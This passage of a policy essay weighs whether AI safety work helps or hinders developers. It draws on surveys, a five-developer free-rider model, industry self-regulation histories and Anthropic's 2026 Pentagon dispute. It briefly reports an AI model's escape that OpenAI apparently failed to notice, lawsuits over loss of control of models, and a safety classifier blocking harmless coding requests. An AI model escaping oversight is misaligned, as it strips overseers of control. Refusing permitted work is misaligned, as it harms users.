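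The order probably hurt progress less than it hurt customers. It covered access to only two of Anthropic's models, and the company could still train new ones. Anthropic lost revenue and goodwill during the nineteen days without its best products, and some of its staff lost a useful tool.

The episode also shows how much the argument depends on the kind of government a developer faces. Safety work reliably protects developers if officials publish a standard and leave alone the companies that meet it. Anthropic asked for something like that in June, saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law. But President Trump declared in September that a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president" was the only control the industry needed, according to The Straits Times. Under that approach, safety teams cannot work out in advance what would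 satisfy the president.

### Whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for law

Safety work might also keep governments from intervening before anything goes wrong, by persuading people that they don't need a law. The best-known test of this idea comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that often demand regulation: voters, environmental activists and government officials.

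The researchers asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a government ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Depending on the version, companies promised containers with either 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and either all companies or only half took part. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for the strict rule in all three groups.

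In the simulations reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4 per cent when it adopted a demanding one. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how demanding the programme was.

If people think about AI in the same way, a single careful developer can do little to reduce demand for law, because the public will want to know about the other developers. A pledge that every developer signs might work well even if it requires very little. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing (exaggerated environmental claims) may be effective, and safety-washing could work just as well. The result supports the claim that voluntary action prevents government intervention, but it gives companies little reason to make that action substantive.

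Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered studies that used real corporate campaigns and involved more than 2,800 Americans. In one, the researchers told some participants about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste and then asked about laws that make buyers pay a deposit on bottles. The promises improved people's opinion of the company but had no significant effect on support for the laws. They also didn't make people more likely to follow Coca-Cola's position on the laws.

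Kim and colleagues' other study was about insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which opinions should be easier to move. Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants were more inclined to think that somebody was already fixing the problem, which reduced their support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which increased it. The two effects largely cancelled out. Dana and Nadler (2019) also found that announcements of better corporate practice can increase support for making the practice compulsory.

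Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment with a whole industry taking part, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who had clearly taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points. This weakens the original finding where it had been strongest. But the study tested only the general public, so the earlier results for activists and officials may still hold. Those results could matter more for AI, since officials issued the June order without a vote.

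Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI companies, with one group hearing about their voluntary safety work and another hearing nothing. The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg comes closest. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for AI rules, which varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the margin for either of the other two features.

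Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control to company control. Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The combined sample also had no clear preference on AI in the workplace. Voluntary safety work may therefore reassure people in some countries and about some uses, but the United States and China, two of the countries where frontier developers most need it to work, are among the less receptive.

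Americans' distrust of AI companies' motives could make it harder for safety work to prevent a backlash. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 per cent of respondents said that the rules AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent said they are mainly meant to protect the public. The pollsters asked about proposed rules, not safety work, but people who distrust one could easily distrust the other.

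### Jobs, electricity and data centres

Even a very successful safety team may not prevent a backlash, because the harms it works on may not be the ones that anger the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for compulsory tests of frontier models covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A model can pass all of these tests and still put people out of work, increase demand for electricity or keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night.

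These nearer concerns are common. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area (31 per cent strongly), and 21 per cent favoured them. Among people with jobs, 41 per cent worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Local opposition could slow the industry more than withdrawing a single model would, because developers need data centres to train all their models.

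Amodei largely accepts the diagnosis. He says AI companies should cover the increases in electricity prices they cause, which Anthropic has already pledged to do, but he sees hostility to data centres as mostly "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He expects those anxieties to keep coming out in other ways unless society deals with them directly. If he is right, neither covering the price increases nor developing a better test for biological weapons will end the backlash.

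One reply is that people's worries about data centres and AI overlap. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, and 57 per cent chose the ban while 21 per cent chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, 47 per cent chose to allow them and support for the ban fell 19 points to 38 per cent, even though such rules have nothing to do with noise, water or electricity prices.

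The drop can't show what safety rules would achieve on their own, much less what voluntary safety work would, because the rules were compulsory and combined safety and security requirements with job protections such as retraining for workers. The survey was also online, and respondents don't have to live beside the data centre, so their answers may not predict how local residents would react.

The international survey offers a little more support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's views of AI's risks predicted whether they wanted AI regulated, while their occupations did not. This could mean that general fear of AI matters more than a personal threat to one's job, and that safety work can reduce the fear. The researchers instead took it as a sign that people in all kinds of work share the worry about jobs. If so, a developer would have to address employment itself before the hostility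 faded.

The objection seems right about work on catastrophic risk. Such work can prevent the rare accident that would turn public worry into panic, but it does little to reduce existing hostility. Safety work on everyday harms, such as limits on what chatbots discuss with children, has a better chance of doing that. Job losses are harder to address, because the developer's customers are often paying for AI in order to save on labour.

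### Warnings that provoke hostility

Honest warnings can also turn people against AI, since the surveys suggest that people who see more risk want more regulation. The warnings can influence governments too. Amodei wrote that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, proved that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Officials who believed this had good reason to treat a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as a national security issue.

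Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public in October 2026, warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The political risks include Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which followed the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Anthropic said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay or drop purchases.

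The passage in Anthropic's prospectus shows that its management thinks a safety position could lose the company business. It does not show that a wider backlash is likely, because a prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. The hostility it describes came from the government, which safety work was supposed to keep friendly. Rivals that took a more accommodating position could gain from that hostility.

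Defenders of open warnings can answer that silence would do more harm. If a company hides a danger and an accident exposes it, the public learns of the danger and the concealment together. The letter from the House Democrats fits this argument, since they were troubled by both the escape and OpenAI's apparent failure to notice it in time. Fear also doesn't have to lead to a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it, yet most respondents preferred safety standards to a ban.

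Anthropic wants some government intervention. Amodei wants a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Warnings that lead voters to demand such a body would serve that aim. But a company that wants this can't also promise that its safety work will keep the government away. It can at most offer a predictable law in place of sudden orders like the one in June, and that law would give the same certainty to rivals that had never issued any warnings.

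## When one company's accident slows the others

The one-developer formula assumes that a company loses time only to its own accidents. It can also lose time to another company's accidents, because the companies share a reputation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about this in its October 2026 prospectus. The company said that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

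This gives Anthropic a strong reason to want careful rivals but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because preventing an industry-wide stoppage mostly saves time for other companies. Economists say a firm free-rides when it benefits from work that others do.

### Five developers who stop together

Suppose n equal developers share the industry's accidents between them, so that each has L/n accidents per running year if it does no safety work. When any one of them has an accident, all of them stop for D years. Developer i, which spends a share s_i of its effort on safety, then has a long-run speed of

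v_i = (1 − s_i) / (1 + D·Σ(L/n)·e^(−k·s_j))

where the sum runs over all n developers. A developer pays for its own safety work in the top line, but the stoppages in the bottom line are the same for everybody.

The table uses the same inputs as the worked example (L = 0.5, D = 1 and k = 10) but splits the industry among five developers. The careful developers spend 13.4 per cent of their effort on safety, and the careless ones spend none.

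| Careful developers | Speed of each careful one | Speed of each careless one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.77 | – |

If all five developers do safety work, each one's speed rises from 0.67 to 0.77, about the same 15 per cent gain as the single developer's. But if only one does safety work, its speed drops to 0.61, while the other four rise to 0.70. And when all five are doing it, any one of them can go from 0.77 to 0.83 by stopping, which slows the other four. With these inputs, each developer is fastest when it does no safety work, whatever the others do.

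Starting with a smaller amount of safety work doesn't help. If a developer acts alone, the first 1 per cent of effort it puts into safety recovers about 3.3/n per cent of its speed, where n is the number of developers. That is a modest net gain with two developers, almost no gain with three, and a loss with four or more.

In the table, three careful developers out of five move slightly faster than they would if nobody were careful, so an agreement can benefit its members without covering the whole industry. Members would have to tolerate two outsiders moving at 0.78, though, and a company in a race may be unwilling to do that.

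A company that cares only about its rank has even less reason to join. A shared stoppage delays every developer equally, so it does not affect any comparison between two of them. A careful developer moves at 87 per cent of a careless rival's speed no matter how many accidents it prevents.

Real stoppages may not affect all companies equally. After the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its research while its rivals kept working. But even if only the company at fault stops, each developer in this example has an accident only once in ten running years. At that rate, as before, safety work saves time only if each stoppage lasts more than thirteen months. If everyone stops for a year, a company gains by starting safety work alone only if causing the accident would keep it stopped for nearly seven months longer than the rest.

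### Why markets may supply too little safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion without a formula in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began with the ordinary economic case for safe products. Customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and a company that sells one risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and burdensome regulation. If everyone had perfect information and companies bore the full cost of the harm they caused, companies would invest about the right amount in safety.

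They doubted this would work for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as passengers can't inspect the software in an aircraft. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor method if a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident about their own models, since nobody can check every possible input.

Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders. Askell and colleagues gave the example of more than 8,000 Volkswagens recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, so a company may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that.

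Competition makes this worse. A developer that cuts its safety work to move faster can expect to gain on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they don't race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If they are right, the evidence from mature industries that safety is good for business partly reflects the effects of law.

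The argument assumes that companies gain a lot by being first. Askell and colleagues admitted that this may be false, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and often face clearer rules. If being first were worth less, companies would be under less pressure to cut corners.

They also listed five things that make cooperation more likely, and the table gives rough numbers for four of them. Developers share a gain of 15 per cent if all are careful and a loss if none is, because they then spend a third of their time stopped. A developer that is careful alone risks losing about 9 per cent, while one that is careless when its rivals are careful gains an advantage of about 8 per cent. The fifth factor is trust, which matters a lot because the other numbers are so close together. Companies can build trust by promising to behave well or by letting somebody check that they do.

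### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and for most of a year federal regulators gave no utility a licence to operate a new reactor. Before the end of 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check their plants, as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended (Claims Journal, 2010).

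Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) writes that its founders started from the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. The institute collects operating data from its members and sends teams to examine their plants. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that these examinations are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

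Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. If a plant doesn't fix its problems, INPO raises the matter with more senior people at the company, up to the board. Its pressure can lead to executives losing their jobs or to a shutdown. In his own slides, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, pressure from other operators, the effect on insurance rates, and its independence from both its members and the regulator. He adds that it works only on nuclear safety.

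Insurance probably mattered a great deal. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners help pay for a large accident at any owner's plant. Devanney, a commentator and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring one another, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The law therefore gave owners a financial stake in each other's safety as well as a reputational one, and insurers gave each company its own reason to score well.

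The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since. According to Camacho, 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Changes of ownership and longer intervals between refuelling explain some of that increase, but it is still the best historical evidence that shared safety work can save an industry time.

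However, INPO saved time only for plants that already existed. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. High costs and weak demand had begun to reduce orders before the accident, so INPO is hardly to blame, but its safety record did not bring the orders back. The nearest equivalent of a new reactor in AI is a new model, and the pace of progress depends on new models. An AI version of INPO might therefore keep existing services running smoothly but do little to help developers improve them faster.

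INPO also couldn't protect its members from the effects of an accident elsewhere. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan stalled the nuclear revival many had expected in the United States and pushed Germany to abandon nuclear power.

Newer companies are less willing to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Some companies said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen the benefits for reliability and are more likely to regard membership as red tape. Most of the companies now exploring new reactors have never built one.

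### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, which set mandatory codes for its members on pollution, accidents and dealings with local residents. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Nash found the same motive more widely, with trade associations imposing environmental codes on their members in industries that people see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

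The chemical companies thus had much the same reason to cooperate as the nuclear utilities. But unlike the utilities' program, Responsible Care in its early years had no independent inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that fell behind. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, described its collective action problems five years after it began.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox measured the programme's effect using American factories' reports of their toxic chemical releases. They found that members had improved more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined, and found no sign that membership had sped up improvement. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

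Lenox's later paper explains how this can happen. Companies with the worst records gain the most from a badge of good conduct, so they have the strongest motive to join. They can then leave the costly work to other members, since the public can't tell who is doing it. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the period, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

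Routine releases are different from accidents, so we can't tell from the study whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. The study does show that a shared scare and a signed code were not enough to make members reduce pollution faster than nonmembers did.

The industry changed the programme afterwards, and by 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. His description of successful programmes would fit INPO well. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and they often have third parties check compliance.

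### Biologists after Asilomar

Molecular biologists restrained themselves before any accident happened. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold.

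The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Over the next two years, Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, the same year the young company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. The drug reached the American market in 1982.

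The general pause lasted about seven months, research recovered quickly, and no federal statute followed. This outcome supports the case for voluntary restraint, but restraint was not its only cause. No accident occurred, new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of bacteria was much less dangerous than people had feared, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. If an early experiment had made people ill, the restraint shown at Asilomar might not have made much difference.

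The scientists' warnings also caused some of the trouble they hoped to avoid. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in the city, and it did not pass a law allowing them until February 1977. The seven-month delay would probably not have happened if biologists had kept quiet about the risks.

The precautions also slowed some teams more than others. A Harvard team competing to make human insulin used natural human DNA, which required such strict containment that the team travelled to a military laboratory in England to do the experiment. Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals, avoided the strictest rules and won. Its method needed less safety work, which is much easier to reconcile with the strong version of the claim than simply doing more safety work.

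Asilomar was also backed by a sanction, because the NIH could withdraw the grants that most American academic biologists depended on. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he treated patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. But in 1975 there were very few of them, and nobody stood to lose a large market by waiting a few months.

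### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

A shared reputation brought the utilities together, and AI developers have one too, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. But only some of the conditions that made the utilities behave responsibly apply to AI developers.

Inspection is the most advanced part, since government institutes and private testers already examine frontier models and Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators. INPO had an easier job, though, because emergency shutdowns are simple to count, so operators can compare plants and argue about the grades. In 2019 Askell and colleagues wrote that the ability to measure the expected harm of a particular AI system was extremely limited, and boards still have no accepted figure for comparing how dangerous their company is with others.

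No industry body can discipline a frontier AI developer as INPO disciplines a nuclear operator. Courts might eventually single out the company at fault. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their models. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the bill Anthropic is promoting would let the government block a release only if there is an imminent risk that the model will kill more than 50 people. That threshold would exclude most accidents that could damage the industry's reputation.

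Insurance looks even weaker. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. Insurers can't reward a careful developer with lower premiums if they won't sell it a policy. Owners of nuclear plants had the same difficulty, and Congress responded by limiting their liability and making them share the cost of one another's accidents. A similar arrangement for frontier AI developers would give each of them a direct financial interest in the others' safety work, but none exists.

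Most of the utilities were also local monopolies in 1979, so a plant could tell others about its mistakes without losing customers to them. No safety institute could create that advantage for frontier AI developers, which sell to the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers. According to Lansing, Anthropic's prospectus says that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". An agreement among rivals to slow down could also look like collusion, which is presumably why an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together.

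Anthropic's choices fit the arithmetic of the five developers quite well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will take on embedded evaluators alone but will pace its models only if the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators slow a developer fairly little, but pacing slows it a lot, and most of the benefit would go to its rivals if it paced alone.

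## Trust as a way to win customers and money

Anthropic expects customers to pay it for being careful, even though it may be unwilling to slow down alone. The argument is that safety work earns trust, which attracts customers, investors and good staff. Money from customers and investors buys computing power, which helps the developer build better models sooner. "Faster" means that one developer gains on its rivals, so this is the strong version of the claim. The argument also avoids the free-rider problem, because customers pay the particular company they trust.

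A developer that spends 13.4 per cent of its resources on safety, as in the worked example, has 86.6 per cent left for everything else. To have as much left over as a rival that does no safety work, it needs about 15.5 per cent more money than the rival, which trust would have to bring in. This leaves aside any stoppages that the safety work prevents. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic divided that money in the same way, trust would have to account for about $2.3 billion of it. The true figure would be higher, because serving extra customers also takes computing power.

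### What people say and what they do

Distrust of AI is common, but it doesn't seem to stop people from using it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times reported that only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 per cent used AI regularly. At least a fifth therefore did so without being willing to trust it. Many users weren't cautious either, since 66 per cent relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and 56 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI.

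Raimondo's claim that trust speeds adoption could still be true. People who distrust AI may use it less often, or only for small things. But the survey is weak evidence of what they would do if a developer became more trustworthy. Someone who tells a pollster they distrust AI may still be unwilling to give up a tool that saves them an hour a day writing reports. Many people also use whatever their employer has bought. And because the survey asked about AI in general, it doesn't show whether safety work would win a developer customers from a rival.

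A consumer's trust is worth much less to an AI developer than a large company's trust, since few consumers pay for AI. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 but just over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one for every eighteen users.

### What business buyers pay for

Business customers provide about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Some say safety affects what these customers buy. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for its report *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. The most common reason they gave for switching models was security and safety, at 46 per cent, followed by price at 44 and performance at 42.

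Whether this supports the claim depends on what an IT manager means by "security and safety". The manager is probably thinking of leaked customer records or a chatbot that gives out wrong prices, and is less likely to be thinking of a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon.

Buyers can at least roughly check a model's reliability, privacy and security. For example, an insurer can run a model on old claims and count the errors, read the contract to see how long the supplier keeps its data, and hire people to attack the system. The insurer also gets most of the benefit, because it would otherwise have paid for the errors and leaks. A developer that does well on reliability, privacy and security can therefore reasonably expect to win business.

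Preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control is much harder to sell. If a model refuses to help a terrorist, an insurer that pays for the model is no safer than one that buys from another developer. The paying customer may also get a worse product, as Fable 5's users did when its new classifier blocked more of their harmless coding requests. Monitoring for misuse can also conflict with privacy, since the developer has to look at what customers do and may need to keep records. Mowshowitz mentions Fable's "data retention issues" when explaining why Anthropic had a poor third quarter.

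Work on catastrophic risk can still help sales indirectly. A buyer who can't inspect a model might assume that a company that worries about biological weapons is also careful with passwords. Anthropic has probably benefited from this. 9to5Mac says the company's studies and reports helped make it a reference point for responsibility in the AI market. But companies that safety-wash, or exaggerate their commitment to safety, benefit from the same assumption.

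### Anthropic's growth

Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money has so far coincided with rapid growth at Anthropic, the frontier developer best known for caution. Its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, Nolan reports. It had reached $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion by the third, a twelvefold increase in a year. This shows that a reputation for safety doesn't have to ruin a company commercially, but it doesn't show that the reputation caused the growth.

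Analysts mostly attribute Anthropic's lead to things other than trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits largely the company's early focus on business customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) emphasises Claude Code, a programming tool, and puts Anthropic's share of the business coding market at 54 per cent. Customers have built the tool so deeply into their software processes and compliance systems that switching to another model would be difficult. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas the difficulty of switching doesn't fade in the same way.

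Coding also explains the timing of Anthropic's revenue growth better than caution does. Anthropic already had a reputation for caution in 2022, when it held back its first chatbot, and in 2024 Perrigo described it as the frontier company most expressly committed to safety. Because that reputation had changed so little, it can't easily explain why revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

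Growth then slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz blames this mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and the government's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June may have put some buyers off. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Customers who highly valued safety for its own sake would presumably have been less sensitive to these factors.

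Business buyers probably want a certain minimum of safety and then choose on performance, price and convenience. Banks and hospitals might not consider a developer with a record of leaks. Once several developers meet that minimum, more work on catastrophic risk probably won't win many contracts. This supports the weak version of the claim, since the developer recovers part of what it spends on safety, but it barely supports the strong one.

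### From money to computing power

Perrigo writes that Dario Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped discover that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. In 2024 Amodei expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion each to train and thought the next generation might cost $10 billion. A developer that can't raise that much will fall behind, so the last step in the argument, that money helps developers move faster, is fairly strong.

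Anthropic has been able to raise money. It priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares itself, for roughly $79 billion before fees. By then it had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

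However, developers can't turn money into computing power immediately. Anthropic has had to rent some of its capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Anthropic said these commitments were the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

Safety probably helped Anthropic most with its earliest investors. Some of its first money came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and took catastrophic AI risk seriously early on. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Sam Bankman-Fried, later jailed for fraud, invested $500 million through his company FTX. Without such backers, Anthropic might never have reached the frontier, which supports the claim. But they cared about safety for its own sake, and there are far too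 few of them to pay for $895 billion of commitments.

Later investors' motives are harder to determine. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects against shareholders' profits. Investors still bought the shares, but that doesn't mean they paid more because of the mission. Google, which isn't generally seen as a safety start-up, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion in the same year, according to Axios.

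Trust can also bring in staff. Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more OpenAI employees joined them soon after they founded Anthropic. Amodei told Perrigo that the founders came together over trust and shared values. Fourteen experienced people made a big difference to a new company. It is harder to know why people join now, because Anthropic can offer valuable shares as well as a mission.

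Anthropic's safety positions could make hiring harder. The company warns in its prospectus that criticism from powerful politicians might lead to worse treatment for its staff in visa decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the Pentagon as a customer because it would not loosen its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

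Hegseth wanted the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept those terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI then took over the Pentagon work with a deal worth up to $200 million. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

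Many consumers sided with Anthropic. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. American downloads of Claude rose 37 per cent on 27 February and another 51 per cent the next day, doubling in two days. Claude's revenue from subscriptions in the app rose by about 60 per cent over the same two days. On 28 February Claude took first place in Apple's American App Store rankings, and nearly four times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before. Claude did not overtake ChatGPT in daily American downloads until 2 March.

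Those percentages make the shift look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, and it had only 2 per cent fewer daily users in America than the previous week. Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. 9to5Mac reports that it first entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

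The new users may not have been rewarding safety work. They were responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model in certain ways, which anybody can understand without knowing how the company tests its models. Around the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. A public that followed safety work closely might have held that against the company, but Claude still went to the top of the charts.

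### What the refusal cost

Business customers reacted more cautiously. Hegseth had said that government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology throughout their business. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and did not affect most customers. A contractor's lawyers would have struggled to be certain who was right.

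When Anthropic sued in March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists some of the affected deals: one customer had paused a $15 million deal, another had halved a $10 million one, and two financial firms refused to close deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. Anthropic also cut its forecast for annual public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million. It gave these figures while asking a court for help, so it had good reason to stress its losses.

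The financial firms' demand is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim. They seem to have worried about what the government would do to Anthropic over its stand on military use, and they had no obvious reason to think that Claude had become less safe.

Even so, the losses were small beside Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and at the third-quarter rate it earned the full value of the Pentagon contract in little more than a day. Nobody knows how much the company would have earned without the dispute, so this doesn't prove that the refusal paid for itself. A judge had also paused the ban in March, which probably spared the company the worst of what Rao feared. The safest conclusion is that a developer with a very popular product can afford to lose a customer like the Pentagon, though a smaller company with the same principles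 might not have survived the dispute.

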